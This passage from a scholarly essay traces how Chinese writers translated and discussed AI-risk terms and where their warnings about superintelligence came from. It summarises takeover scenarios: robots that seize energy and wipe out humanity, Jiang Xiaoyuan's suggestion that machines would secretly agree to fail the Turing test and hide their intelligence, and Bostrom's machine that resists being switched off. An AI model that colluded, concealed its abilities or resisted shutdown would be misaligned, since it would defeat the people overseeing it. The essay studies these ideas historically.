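In the philosophy of mind, "strong AI" is John Searle's name for the claim that a computer running the right program would really have a mind. Popular writers use it for a machine that can do whatever people can do, and occasionally for superintelligence. The Chinese translation, 强人工智能, has the same ambiguity. Wang writes in the column that machines that reach 强人工智能 will have a higher IQ than humans, but does not discuss whether they will have minds.

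The two senses lead to different arguments. Someone who follows Searle can argue that 强人工智能 is impossible because programs manipulate symbols without understanding them, but that does not answer a warning about machines that outperform people without understanding anything. A pessimist who uses the word for dangerous machines, and also takes it to imply a mind, can easily make the mistake of concluding that only a machine with a mind is dangerous. The self-consciousness condition could thus enter a Chinese argument through a definition, without supporting reasoning. English speakers can confuse the two senses too, so finding this confusion in a Chinese text is weak evidence of the text's sources.

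The alternative, 通用人工智能, avoids the problem because 通用 only means "for general use", as in a tool that fits many jobs. The Chinese version of Yudkowsky's chapter uses it to translate "artificial general intelligence". The same translation uses 一般智力, 普通智力 and 通用智慧 for human general intelligence, which hides from the reader that people and the hypothetical machine are supposed to have the same ability.

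Some translators dropped the distinction. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's bilingual slides, *Future of AI, Safety & Security*, which cite work from 2016, have a page headed "Concerns About A(G)I", but the Chinese heading refers only to 人工智能 (AI). Stephen Hawking's warning about "full artificial intelligence" becomes one about 完全人工智能, a literal translation that matches neither of the usual terms. The Chinese text keeps the "positive impacts" of superintelligence but softens "negative impacts" to 一些问题 ("some problems").

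### Alignment

对齐 ordinarily means to line things up, as in the word processor command that aligns text to the left. Its use for making a machine's goals match human ones is a recent import. The Chinese version of Yudkowsky's chapter uses 友好人工智能 ("friendly AI") and does not contain 对齐. English usage changed from Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" to "alignment", and Chinese followed.

The older term, 友好 ("friendly"), lost its distinct technical form in translation. Yudkowsky told readers that he would capitalise "Friendly" to distinguish the technical meaning from the ordinary one. The translators kept this statement, but Chinese has no capital letters, so the technical term looks the same as the ordinary word in the rest of the text. A reader could easily conclude that the problem is to build a polite machine, when Yudkowsky meant one whose goals remain beneficial however often it rewrites itself.

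The word 对齐 ("alignment") does not specify what should line up with what. Yang Qingfeng and Zhou describe two common misunderstandings of it. One reduces alignment to putting values into machines, which they call the trap of value embedding. The other treats alignment as a purely technical task, which they consider more harmful because it conceals the real problems. English speakers disagree about "alignment" in much the same way, so the Chinese word is probably not the cause of these misunderstandings.

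对齐 is better evidence of a Western source than most of the vocabulary. An author who independently concluded that machines should want what people want would more naturally have used a word such as 一致 (yīzhì, "consistent") or 符合 (fúhé, "accord with"). 对齐 is a term from page layout, and its use here makes sense mainly as a translation of "align". It doesn't show which English text an author drew on, and by 2024 an author could have picked it up from any Chinese newspaper.

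### Existential risk: survival or being

Yudkowsky's translators rendered "existential risk" as 生存危机, "survival crisis", a phrase that in everyday Chinese can describe the situation of a company close to bankruptcy. The word 危机 suggests trouble that has already started, whereas a risk may never happen. The later form 生存风险, "survival risk", avoids this problem. The third form, 存在风险, replaces "survival" with "existence".

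The translators also narrowed the definition of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition, quoted in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres 2015), covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The Chinese text, which translates Yudkowsky's paraphrase, covers only outcomes that permanently wipe out all intelligent life on Earth, or all possibility of producing such life. If a machine kept humanity alive forever in a comfortable zoo, Bostrom's definition would count this as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost nearly everything it might have become. The Chinese definition would exclude it, since the people in the zoo would be intelligent and could have children.

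A later passage might have corrected the impression, because Bostrom sorted existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and only bangs are sudden extinctions. But in the Chinese chapter, the translators rendered "bang variety" as 爆炸变异, roughly "explosive mutation", and transliterated the other three terms. "Shriek" became 史瑞克, the Chinese name of the cartoon ogre Shrek. Few readers can have understood from this that humanity might survive and still lose its future.

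The other rendering, 存在风险, is ambiguous in a more philosophical way. In ordinary speech 存在 means "to exist", but philosophers also use it for "being", as in 《存在与时间》, the Chinese title of Heidegger's *Being and Time*. Adding 论 (lùn, "theory") gives 存在论 (cúnzàilùn), ontology, the study of what it is to be. A Chinese writer can therefore use 存在 both for the danger that humanity will cease to exist and for a question about the nature of human being, whereas an English writer has to switch from "existential" to "ontological" and may notice the change of subject. Zhao Tingyang also uses existence in the broader sense when he speaks of an "existential upgrade".

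The clearest example is Yang Qingfeng's *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (2026) ("Superintelligence and the resolution of ontological dilemmas"), which argues that critics who dismiss superintelligence as media talk miss its ontological significance. Yang suggests that superintelligence might even solve ontological puzzles, and that its meaning lies in questions that go beyond experience. Yang's claim is about superintelligence and 存在 ("being"), not human extinction.

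Attributing Yang's position to a play on words would be unfair. In an earlier article, *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), Yang lists the existential and the ontological separately, as terms that different disciplines prefer. Writers in English also move from survival to ontology, without the Chinese word to help them. The philosopher Eisikovits (2023) argued in *AI Is an Existential Threat* that the existential risk is "more philosophical than apocalyptic". *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (2025) starts from the fear that AI may ruin our hopes, then examines who "we" are and whether "we" could include superintelligent machines. The Chinese word makes this step easier, but an author who takes it may have good reasons.

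Replacing 存在风险 with 灭绝风险 (mièjué fēngxiǎn), "extinction risk", usually shows which meaning a Chinese author intends. If the argument still works, it can be compared with the sixth Western premise. If it no longer makes sense, the author either means Bostrom's broader category, as in the zoo example, or has moved from the Western argument to a question about being.

### Names and mistakes as markers

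Chinese writers spell foreign names with characters chosen for their sound, and several characters fit most syllables. Bostrom is therefore 博斯特罗姆 in some texts, 博斯崔曼 in others, and 波斯特洛姆 in the form usually attributed to CITIC Press's edition of *Superintelligence*. If that attribution is right, the edition and the Chinese version of Yudkowsky's chapter spell Bostrom's name differently. They also differ in the main term, which is 超级智能 in the edition's title and mostly 超级智慧 in the chapter. The attribution and the edition's wording for "intelligence explosion" and "existential risk" still need to be checked against a printed copy. That wording would be more useful evidence than the title, because fewer people could have learned it without opening the book.

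Some spellings of "Bostrom" are better evidence than others of what an author has read. Anyone who transcribes the name by the usual conventions is likely to arrive at 博斯特罗姆, so that spelling is weak evidence. The spelling 波斯特洛姆 is less predictable. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of authors who used the CITIC edition spell the name this way and 5 per cent of other authors do. Authors who used the edition are then 12 times as likely to use this spelling, and a reader who sees it should raise the estimated chance that an author used the edition from, say, 20 per cent to 75 per cent.

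The 5 per cent allows for people who copied the name from a review, a footnote or another essay. Editors also standardise names, which can remove a marker or create a false one. The most revealing case would be an author who cites the English original in the notes but writes 波斯特洛姆 in the text. The English book doesn't contain that spelling, so the author had probably seen the Chinese edition or a text that draws on it.

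Mistakes are better markers than names, because there is less reason for two people to make the same one. Several in the Chinese version of Yudkowsky's chapter would be easy to recognise:

- Moore's law is 摩尔定理, "Moore's theorem", where the normal term is 摩尔定律. Asimov's laws of robotics have become theorems too.
- The giant cheesecake fallacy is 大蛋糕谬误, "the big cake fallacy", without the cheese.
- The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler is 德雷克斯勒 in one section and 卓克斯勒 in another.
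- Neither of the two spellings of Vernor Vinge's name matches the 文奇 in Wang's column.

If an essay had applied "Moore's theorem" to friendly AI and warned of a Shrek-style crisis, those phrases would have identified its source even without footnotes.

Some translations leave no such trace of the name. Zhu Xiaohu's Chinese version of Bostrom's 2018 working paper on the vulnerable world, *弱势世界假设*, keeps "Nick Bostrom" in Latin letters, but its word for "vulnerable" is distinctive. Zhu chose 弱势, as in 弱势群体, "disadvantaged groups". The preface uses 脆弱, "fragile", for the world that needs stabilising, which is much closer to Bostrom's idea of a civilisation that a single invention could destroy. An author who writes about a 弱势, or "disadvantaged", world has very probably used Zhu's version.

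### Taiwan and Hong Kong

In Taiwan the usual term for artificial intelligence is 人工智慧, which contains the word for wisdom, 智慧, and the published translation of Bostrom's book uses the same word in its title. A Hong Kong librarian's introduction to the book gives the title as 《超智慧》, the translator as 唐澄暐 and the author's name as 伯斯特隆姆, a fourth spelling. The librarian uses the mainland term 人工智能 for AI in general, so the introduction combines the two vocabularies. The Taiwanese bookseller Tenlong lists the English edition under the provisional title 超智能 and refers customers to the translation, 超智慧.

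A mainland essay that wrote Bostrom's name as 伯斯特隆姆 would point to the Taiwanese edition as its source. The term 超智慧 alone would not be enough evidence, because it also appears in the Chinese version of Yudkowsky's chapter.

These regional differences also offer clues to who translated that chapter, which is still unknown. The translation uses mainland vocabulary. AI is 人工智能, software is 软件 and a programmer is 程序员, where a Taiwanese translator would normally have written 人工智慧, 軟體 and 程式設計師. The file also has 着称 for 著称 ("to be known for"), another conversion error like 折迭, which might suggest a translator from Taiwan. Most likely, someone wrote the translation in mainland Chinese and the file was in traditional characters for a time. But some conversion programs also replace regional vocabulary, so a Taiwanese translator remains possible.

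### 智 and 能

Sun built a theory of AI risk on the two characters of 智能, the Chinese translation of "intelligence". In the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, Sun calls the translation ingenious because its two characters can carry different meanings. 智 (zhì), often translated as "wisdom", stands for understanding, reasoning, explanation, judgement and the correction of one's own mistakes. 能 (néng) stands for what a system can do, how fast and how well, including recognition, generation, control, search and prediction. English speakers can make the same distinction, but they need other words because "intelligence" does not divide into two such parts.

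Sun argues that present systems have much 能 and little 智. Because they act quickly and write fluently, people overestimate their understanding, which becomes a problem when they are used in a hospital or a court. Sun therefore adds a third element, 事 (shì), the task. A system nobody can explain may be harmless in a game but unacceptable in medical diagnosis, while a modest system with clear limits might be safe in both. Sun wants the law to account for all three elements and criticises the EU's AI Act for classifying systems mainly by task.

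The theory also sets out four stages, which Sun adapted from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart's account of how people acquire skills. At stage 0 a machine is weak in both ability and understanding. At stage 1 its ability exceeds its understanding, at stage 2 its understanding catches up, and at stage 3 the two merge. Sun admits that this is an analogy and not an empirical law. Measurement is also a problem because nobody can observe 智 directly. Anyone applying the law must infer it from performance, such as whether a system can explain its answers, apply what it has learned to a new field and recognise its own errors.

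Sun locates the danger in a different place from Bostrom. Bostrom's narrow concept of intelligence covers both sides of Sun's distinction, since prediction falls under 能 and means-ends reasoning under 智. For Sun, the characteristic risk comes from the gap between ability and understanding, and it shrinks as understanding catches up. On Bostrom's argument, a machine that had closed this gap but still had the wrong goal would be the most dangerous, because it would understand people well enough to outwit them. Sun's scheme does not treat goals separately, so unless 智 includes wanting the right things, which Sun does not establish, a machine at stage 3 could still be a paperclip maximiser.

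Sun was not the first to analyse the word 智能 by its parts, and quotes a 2021 article by Chen Fan and Wu Yi that treats it as a combination of 智力 ("intellect") and 能力 ("ability"). Sun's supporting sources are mostly Western. They include Aristotle on skill and wisdom, Searle's argument that a program can handle Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese, and Daniel Dennett's account of why people attribute intentions to machines. A Western philosopher could have reached the same distinction from these sources without knowing Chinese. Sun mentions the Confucian pair of knowledge and action (知 and 行) only in passing.

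The Taiwanese term for AI uses 智慧, in which both characters have to do with wisdom or cleverness and neither means ability. A Taiwanese scholar with Sun's views would therefore have to argue for the distinction without help from the word for AI. The characters in 人工智能 gave Sun a memorable way to present the theory and perhaps the first idea for it. They are not evidence that the theory is true, because the translators who chose 智能 wanted an equivalent of "intelligence" and were not analysing the mind.

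### Loans and coinages

None of the seven terms in the table appears to have a purely Chinese origin. Each corresponds closely to an English expression, and Chinese authors often print the English next to it, as ShanghaiTech University still did in July 2026 with "intelligence explosion" and "alignment". The terms are made up of Chinese words, some of them ancient. The philosopher Xunzi defined 智 and 能 one after the other in the third century BC. But an old word with a new technical meaning is still a loan if that meaning came from abroad.

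The Chinese term for artificial intelligence, 人工智能, may have come through Japanese, since the Japanese 人工知能 differs from it by only one closely related character. Even so, the term would still originate in English. Weblio's Japanese terms for superintelligence and the intelligence explosion, 超知能 and 知能爆発, also translate the English part by part.

Chinese authors built some expressions from the borrowed ones, and these have no English model. The best examples are Sun's 能—智错配, the "mismatch of ability and understanding", and 能—智—事适配, the "fit" of both with the task. Such coinages are more useful than the common vocabulary for identifying independent thought, because a Chinese philosopher discussing superintelligence will use 超级智能 whether the argument comes from Bostrom, a film or the philosopher's own thinking.

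## Chinese warnings before 2015 and their sources

A Chinese text published before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* cannot have borrowed from that book, so early texts are the obvious place to look for independent warnings. The oldest one found, from 1963, retells a foreign book's story of robots that enslave people and then destroy them, in order to refute it. The other early texts found also have foreign sources, some of them Soviet. None contains the orthogonality thesis or a general argument for instrumental convergence.

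### Thinking machines under Mao

The Chinese debate about thinking machines began with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. According to Zhang (2024), in *Integrating Humans with Machines*, coverage of cybernetics in Chinese journals grew from 1955, largely through translated Soviet articles. At a Moscow conference in 1962, some speakers held that a machine that behaves like a person could count as conscious. Their opponents replied that consciousness is a product of the social relations of labour, which machines do not have. In 1963, a Chinese psychologist translated a review of the conference.

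In China, opponents of the idea of thinking machines won the debate. Mao Zedong himself rejected the idea in comments on an internal report of December 1963. He used the label "reconciliationists" for people who doubted that machines think but wanted more research on human-machine symbiosis.

A few weeks earlier, on 16 November 1963, a group led by Xiong Maosheng of the philosophy department at Sun Yat-sen University had finished *围绕“机器能否思维”的思想斗争* ("The ideological struggle over whether machines can think"). The university's journal printed it in 1975, after Xiong's death. The paper summarises a book called 《机器人时代》 ("The age of robots") without naming its author. In the book, automation leaves people with nothing to do, while robots take over whole lines of work. Once the robots have learned from experience that they are independent and have seized the sources of energy, they rebel, enslave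 people and finally wipe them out.

This scenario contains two of the six Western premises, the difficulty of control and possible extinction. It also contains the self-consciousness condition, because the robot rebels only after recognising its own independence. The seizure of energy resembles instrumental convergence, but the book, as summarised, does not claim that machines with quite different goals would all try to obtain energy. Its robots also do not improve their own design.

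Xiong's group explained the fear of robots as a symptom of class anxiety, arguing that Western scientists sensed that capitalism was dying and mistook its end for the end of humanity. The group also considered a better objection, that a sufficiently complex machine might begin to think. Some computers could already carry out operations that no plan had directly specified, and Marxists believe that changes in quantity can turn into changes in quality. The group answered that such a change needs the right conditions, and that a lifeless machine lacks the long biological evolution that produced the brain. This would not have answered Bostrom, whose argument requires only that a machine plan well, whether or not that counts as thinking.

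The text also mentions Wiener, probably through a Russian source. The group gives the subtitle of his *Cybernetics* as control and "connection" (联系) in the animal and the machine, where the English has "communication". The Russian title uses связь, which can mean either "connection" or "communication".

A second scenario reached Chinese readers in the same year, when the magazine *Science Pictorial* serialised "Siema", a 1958 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov. Siema is a robot that absorbs huge amounts of information, enhances its own senses and becomes self-conscious. It then tries to dissect its creator alive to study the nervous system. Its motive is research rather than resentment, and in that respect the story is closer to Bostrom than the robot rebellion is. In 1966 the magazine condemned itself for printing the story, and called it reactionary to claim that machines would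 dominate humans.

The participants in these debates were defending the Marxist definition of thought as a product of labour and social practice. Zhang concludes that the debates did not arise from fear that machines might replace or harm people. The lack of home-grown warnings is hard to interpret, however, because an author who feared intelligent machines in 1966 could hardly have said so in print.

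Some opponents of AI came close to the idea of superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *China's Robotics Dream Began in 1972* quotes a magazine that circulated among radical scholars during the Cultural Revolution. The magazine's writers argued that if artificial things could create intelligence, something more intelligent than humans would be bound to appear one day. They considered this conclusion absurd and used it as an argument against AI. In the excerpts, they also attack Deng Xiaoping, which suggests a date of about 1976.

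### The debates of the 1980s

According to CUHK Library, a mass of foreign work on cybernetics and AI became available almost at once after the Cultural Revolution. Chinese authors could again ask whether machines think and what would happen to people living alongside intelligent machines. Tong Tianxiang (童天湘) took part in these debates between about 1979 and 1990. Three searches for Tong's own texts found none, so it remains unknown whether Tong warned that machines might escape control or replace humanity. This is the largest gap in the early evidence. A single essay by Tong giving a reason why machines of all kinds would seek power would change the conclusion about the whole period.

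The foreign books and articles behind the discussion are easier to trace. A Chinese journal translated an article by the American computer scientist Peter Denning, apparently from 1986, under the title *机器真的能思维吗* ("Can machines really think?"). Denning starts from Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether a questioner can tell it from a person. The American futurist Alvin Toffler was much more popular. In *Information Fantasies*, Xiao Liu (2013) recounts how the journal *Dushu* serialised parts of Toffler's *The Third Wave*, and how Toffler toured China in 1983, the year a full translation appeared. Toffler raised the hope that poor countries might skip industrialisation and go straight to an information society. Liu places the robot stories of the period beside debates among Marxist humanists and the new claim that information, not labour, produces value. These discussions were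 mostly about people's place in the economy rather than their survival.

The best-known early Chinese science fiction stories contain few robot revolts. At a seminar summarised in the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*, the scholar Wu Yan said that early Chinese authors mostly portrayed robots as obedient servants. Interest in moral rules for machines grew between 1978 and 1983, and only later generations worried about rebellious AI and "intentional camouflage", meaning machines that hide what they are. Any early writer who did describe a revolt might have taken the idea from abroad. The novelist Chen Qiufan told the same seminar that a whole generation of Chinese science fiction writers had begun by imitating Western ones.

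Wu's account summarizes a very large field. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts nearly a thousand Chinese titles from 1978 to 1983 alone, and a story about a robot revolt could easily be among those nobody has checked for one.

### Asimov, Wiener and de Garis

Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics clearly influenced at least one Chinese author, Wei Yahua. Under these laws a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless obedience would cause harm, and must protect itself as far as the first two rules allow. In January 1981 Wei published "I Decide to Divorce My Robot Wife". The hero chooses a submissive model, Lili, who follows his orders so exactly that she accidentally destroys his research papers. Wei presented the story as a demonstration of flaws in Asimov's laws, according to the entry *Wei Yahua* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

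Lili illustrates part of the control problem, because she does what her owner says and not what he means. Yudkowsky's machine that fills the galaxy with tiny smiles fails in a similar way. Wei described this kind of failure 33 years before *Superintelligence*, but he did so by criticising an American author. Lili also causes trouble only at home, and nothing in the plot suggests that she would resist being switched off or become more intelligent than her husband.

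Wiener's books had a less direct bearing on superintelligence. The Chinese editions of *Cybernetics* and *The Human Use of Human Beings* are usually dated to about 1962 and about 1978, but neither date is confirmed. In the second book, Wiener considers a machine that could govern a society. In the passages Zhang quotes, he sees the danger as people using such a machine to "increase their control over the rest of the human race", not as the machine taking control on its own. A Chinese author who cites Wiener on the dangers of automation may therefore be warning about misuse, unemployment or war. Xiong's group mentioned Wiener's concern about unemployment and war.

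Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, gave Chinese readers a warning much closer to Bostrom's conclusion. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicts that "artilects" (artificial intellects) will far surpass humans by the end of this century. He expects a war between people who want to build them (Cosmists) and people who do not (Terrans) to kill billions. De Garis taught at Wuhan and Xiamen universities from 2006 and received a 3 million yuan grant in 2008 to build an artificial brain. A Chinese edition of the book reportedly appeared in about 2007. Chinese academics could therefore have heard his warning from him in person years before Bostrom's book appeared.

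However, most of the deaths de Garis predicts come from a war between people over whether to build the machines. A Chinese text that drew on him should be recognizable, since his terms "artilect", "Cosmist" and "Terran" are as distinctive as Bostrom's paperclips. None of the texts found here uses these terms or mentions *The Matrix*, another plausible source.

### Earlier than Bostrom, but not free of foreign sources

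The latest warning found from before the English edition of *Superintelligence* appeared only eight days before the book. On 25 June 2014 Science and Technology Daily, a Beijing newspaper, reported Stephen Hawking's remark on American television that AI could become a real danger in the not too distant future. The article also mentions films in which robots rule the world. It was published too early to have drawn on the book, but its warning plainly comes from a Western source.

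| Text | Date in Chinese | What goes wrong | What causes the danger | Foreign source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The age of robots", retold by Xiong's group | Written 1963, printed 1975 | Robots enslave and destroy people | A robot recognises its independence and seizes energy | A foreign book, author unnamed |
| "Siema" | 1963 | A robot tries to dissect its maker | Self-consciousness and a wish to do research | Dneprov |
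| Magazine quoted by ChinaTalk | About 1976 | Machines become more intelligent than people (rejected as absurd) | Artificial intelligence itself | Soviet academicians, as targets |
| Wei's robot story | 1981 | A robot destroys its owner's papers | Literal obedience | Asimov |
| Science and Technology Daily | June 2014 | Machines surpass and rule people | Greater intelligence | Hawking and films |

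All five texts have a foreign source or target, and two of these are Soviet, so a non-Western source or target is not necessarily Chinese. The older scenarios may also share a source with the Western films. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and exterminate humanity, much as in the plot that Xiong's group summarised.

Orthogonality and instrumental convergence do not appear in these texts. That is informative, but the sample is small and leaves out Tong, nearly all the fiction and most philosophy journals of the 1980s and 1990s. The fear of a robot takeover seems to have circulated in Chinese long before Bostrom, but no evidence has yet turned up that his explanation for it did.

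### Jiang Xiaoyuan in 2015

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原), a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is the Chinese pessimist about AI most likely to have drawn his views from fiction. One search for his essays found none on AI before 2015. The earliest statement found is in Liu Liyuan's Wenhui Bao article of 17 April 2015, after the date usually given for the Chinese edition of *Superintelligence*. Jiang and his colleague Mu Yunqiu had just translated an anthology of science fiction from the journal *Nature*. About ten of its stories concern AI, and most of those end badly. Jiang told Liu that Western science fiction writers now follow an unwritten rule that their work should question scientific research and imagine where it might go wrong.

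Jiang first addressed the objection that a copy can never surpass its original. He replied that no theorem proves this and that clever children surpass their parents all the time. He thought that control would start to slip once machines matched people and would be gone completely once they were superintelligent. He used the film *Lucy* as an illustration, because its heroine's abilities grow explosively after she passes a threshold. The forecasts he gave for how quickly machines would go from human level to superintelligence are among the figures that may have come from Tim Urban's essay.

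His other arguments are more personal. Jiang had a board-game program that studied expert games on the internet, and he was winning less than 20 per cent of his games against it. He then found an old Ming dynasty opening that was missing from its database, and his win rate rose to 70 per cent. A programmer could fix this by adding a rule to learn from any opponent who keeps beating the program. Jiang asked whether the program could ever produce such a rule by itself, and said it would be frightening if it did. This is a modest version of self-improvement, in which the machine changes how it learns but does not necessarily get better at making further changes.

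Jiang also suggested that rebellious machines would agree among themselves never to pass the Turing test, so as not to alarm people. Yudkowsky and colleagues had made a similar point about the difficulty of control in 2010, when they warned that an unsafe system might pretend to be benevolent, but Jiang did not cite them. His machines also conspire with one another and hide their intelligence, whereas the system in the 2010 warning hides its intentions. Jiang presented the idea as his own, and he had just translated a volume of science fiction, so he could have arrived at it without reading a philosopher.

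Jiang did name Asimov as a source for his discussion of the machine's growing power. Asimov had assumed that a robot's intelligence is limited by the size of the computer that fits inside its body. Jiang pointed out that the internet removes this limit. A machine on the network could take over thousands of computers, order parts and have them assembled, all without having a body, as in the television series *Person of Interest*. His argument resembles Bostrom's point about acquiring resources, but Jiang described only what a malicious machine could do.

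### The 2017 round table

On 8 July 2017, Wenhui Bao held a round table with Jiang, the Fudan sociologist Yu Hai, the computer scientist Wei Hui and the brain researcher Lin Longnian before an audience of about 300. Several of the newer Western books were probably on sale in Chinese by then. According to the newspaper's record, Jiang and Yu argued for restraint against Wei and Lin.

Jiang now put more weight on unemployment. He observed that AI experts like to say new jobs will replace the old ones, but also say that machines will be able to do more than 90 per cent of all jobs. He asked whether that 90 per cent included the new jobs. He thought mass unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable and might end with AI destroying humanity. He did not explain this last step, and his route to extinction differs from Bostrom's, which requires no social collapse.

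Jiang also used the idiom 养虎为患, "to rear a tiger and suffer for it". He complained that people who say the tiger is still small should consider the danger before deciding to raise it. The idiom closely resembles the fable that opens Bostrom's book, in which sparrows go looking for an owl's egg before they know how to tame an owl, but it is old and familiar in Chinese, so the resemblance is poor evidence that Jiang had read Bostrom. When Jiang pressed Wei about the risks of driverless cars, Wei conceded that researchers think mostly about feasibility while the risks are small or still controllable.

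Lin objected that American and British scientists would carry on if China stopped. Jiang accepted this and compared AI to the atomic bomb, which Einstein had urged Roosevelt to build and later wanted banned. Jiang classed AI as a highly controversial but, for now, unavoidable technology, and his main example was military AI.

The exchanges about consciousness are more useful for tracing sources. Wei wanted research to stop short of simulating human consciousness and cited two American films in support, *I, Robot* and *A.I.* Lin expected conscious robots to become a major goal of research. Yu held that machines could end humanity only if they were conscious. Yu drew on Marx's theory of alienation, in which something people have made turns against them, and quoted Engels in praise of human thought. Yu also cited the *Book of Changes*, where the great virtue of heaven and earth is to give life,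 to argue that human existence comes before every other principle. That quotation is the clearest Chinese source in the discussion, but it supports the value of survival, not the claim that machines threaten it.

The self-consciousness condition therefore had at least two sources in China independent of Bostrom. One was foreign robot fiction, from "Siema" to *I, Robot*. Xu Yingjin has since argued that such films distort the public's idea of AI. The other was the Marxist debate of the 1960s, whose participants treated "Can machines think?" and "Are machines conscious?" as nearly the same question. A Chinese philosopher educated in that tradition could easily assume that a machine without consciousness is only a tool and so cannot turn against anyone.

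Jiang's case had changed since 2015, but it had hardly moved toward Bostrom's. He repeated the idea that a machine might deliberately fail the Turing test, but in his reported remarks he no longer discussed the speed of the step to superintelligence. In the audience discussion, he responded to the suggestion that people might merge with machines and become gods. He said this might be only a gentle form of extinction, since anyone whose memories could be implanted might no longer know who they were. Kurzweil had expected the merged civilization to remain human. The idea of becoming gods could come from Harari's *Homo Deus* or his Beijing lecture, but Jiang named neither Harari nor Kurzweil.

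## Three sceptics: Zhai Zhenming, Xu Yingjin and Yuan Wei

The self-consciousness condition can reassure people as well as alarm them. If a machine must be conscious to turn against humanity, and no machine is conscious, there is nothing to fear yet. Zhai Zhenming, a professor of philosophy at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, and Peng Xiaoyun, a doctoral student in the same department, reasoned roughly like this in *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How will 'strong artificial intelligence' change the world?", 2016). In *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Artificial intelligence: to rule or to serve humanity?", 2021), Yuan Wei, of the same university's School of Marxism, went further and denied that AI could ever rule people. In *阐释的偏差* ("Deviations of interpretation", 2022), Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, blamed the cinema for the fear.

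### What they cite

Zhai and Peng's notes are good evidence that they consulted Bostrom's book. Six of the 23 notes cite *Superintelligence* with a Kindle location, which someone who knew the book only from newspapers is unlikely to have had. The notes also resolve some doubts about the translations. They cite the 2015 CITIC Press edition and spell Bostrom's name 波斯特洛姆, as that edition reportedly does. They list the Chinese translation of *The Singularity Is Near* as published by China Machine Press on 1 October 2011.

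Zhai and Peng probably used Bostrom's book more for background than for its proposals on control. Four of their six references to it fall in the first sixth, where Bostrom covers the history of AI and the possible routes to superintelligence. The last is at location 2,416 of the file's 5,236, so none comes from the second half.

Yuan lists 33 references, and Bostrom is not among them. Ten are by Chinese authors, six are volumes of Marx and Engels, and most of the other 17 are Western works on AI. Yuan's framework, historical materialism, also came from Europe, though Chinese universities have taught it for generations. Yuan takes part of the definition of AI from one of the Chinese references, a 1978 article by Chen Bu on the philosophy of AI. If the reference is correct, the article's title used the word 人工智能 in print a year before the paper to which Sun Xiaoxia traces the word.

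Xu cites neither Bostrom nor Kurzweil. The Western scholarship in Xu's notes consists of a psychology paper by Nicholas Epley and colleagues, Philippa Foot's article on the trolley problem and a paper by Rosalind Picard on computers that recognise emotion.

| Author | Western source | Version used | Citation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and Peng | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | CITIC Press, 2015 | Mostly background, to judge by the locations |
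| Zhai and Peng | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | China Machine Press, 2011 | Background |
| Zhai and Peng | Hawking on controlling AI | English, online | Probably a worry to answer |
| Zhai and Peng | Stuart Russell on programming values | English, online | Target |
| Yuan | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | China Machine Press, 2017 printing | Target |
| Yuan | Hawking on extinction | Chinese, online, 2017 | Target, then reinterpreted |
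| Yuan | Harari, *Homo Deus* | CITIC Press, 2017 | Target, then partly accepted |
| Yuan | Searle's Chinese room | Chinese anthology, 2006 | Support |
| Yuan | Marx and Engels | Chinese collected works | Support |
| Xu | Epley and colleagues | English, 2008 | Support |
| Xu | Foot | English, 1967 | Background |
| Xu | Films, mostly American | Not applicable | Target |

Yuan mistakenly counts Kurzweil among those who worry that AI will rule or destroy humanity, quoting him alongside Hawking and Zhao Tingyang. In the quoted passage, Kurzweil says that future computers will be human even though they are not biological, which he regarded as good news. Yuan seems to have needed the passage to support the claim that everyone who fears AI secretly assumes that it is a person with greater abilities. Kurzweil comes close to describing AI that way, but Hawking's warning, quoted just before, contains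 no such assumption.

### Machines as tools

Zhai and Peng held that AlphaGo learns only in a metaphorical sense. It adjusts itself but remains a tool. Passing the Turing test would not give a machine intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about something) or felt experience. So if such a machine went out of control, the accident would be of the same kind as the failure of an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant.

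This comparison is less reassuring than Zhai and Peng intended. A burst dam can kill thousands of people, but it does not work around the engineers who try to repair it. Bostrom's machine would work around engineers who tried to switch it off, because being switched off would prevent it from reaching its goal. Zhai and Peng would need to show that a machine without intentionality cannot plan in this way.

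Yuan tried to show something like that. His central concept is practice (实践), the deliberate activity by which people change the world and are themselves changed. Marx observed that even the worst architect, unlike the best bee, first builds the structure in his head. Yuan argued that a machine has no such plan because it only follows instructions. He applied this to machine learning too, since the algorithm fixes in advance what the machine can learn and how. He also argued that a machine cannot invent anything beyond the limits of its algorithm and does not know what it is doing. For the last point he relied on Searle's Chinese room, the argument that a program can handle symbols without understanding them, and added that AlphaGo did not know it was playing Go.

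Yuan concluded that AI is "machine 2.0", a product of human abilities that can replace some mental work as earlier machines replaced physical work. Yuan argued that AI has no needs, not even an animal's need for food, and therefore cannot rule anyone. Xiong Maosheng's group had reached a similar conclusion at the same university in 1963, also from Marxist premises, but Yuan does not cite the group.

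Yuan thought that understanding the basic techniques makes AI much less mysterious, but the Chinese version of Yudkowsky's chapter opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. Later systems have shown that this warning applies to Yuan's claim about creativity. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Hello, AI* (2026) is an introductory textbook with fourteen chapters and a glossary of 110 terms. The AI model Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the text and drew the diagrams on 2 September 2026, and the professor who teaches the course checked them. Yuan could reply that the model only carried out instructions, but an instruction to write a textbook specifies very little of what goes into it.

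### Fear learned at the cinema

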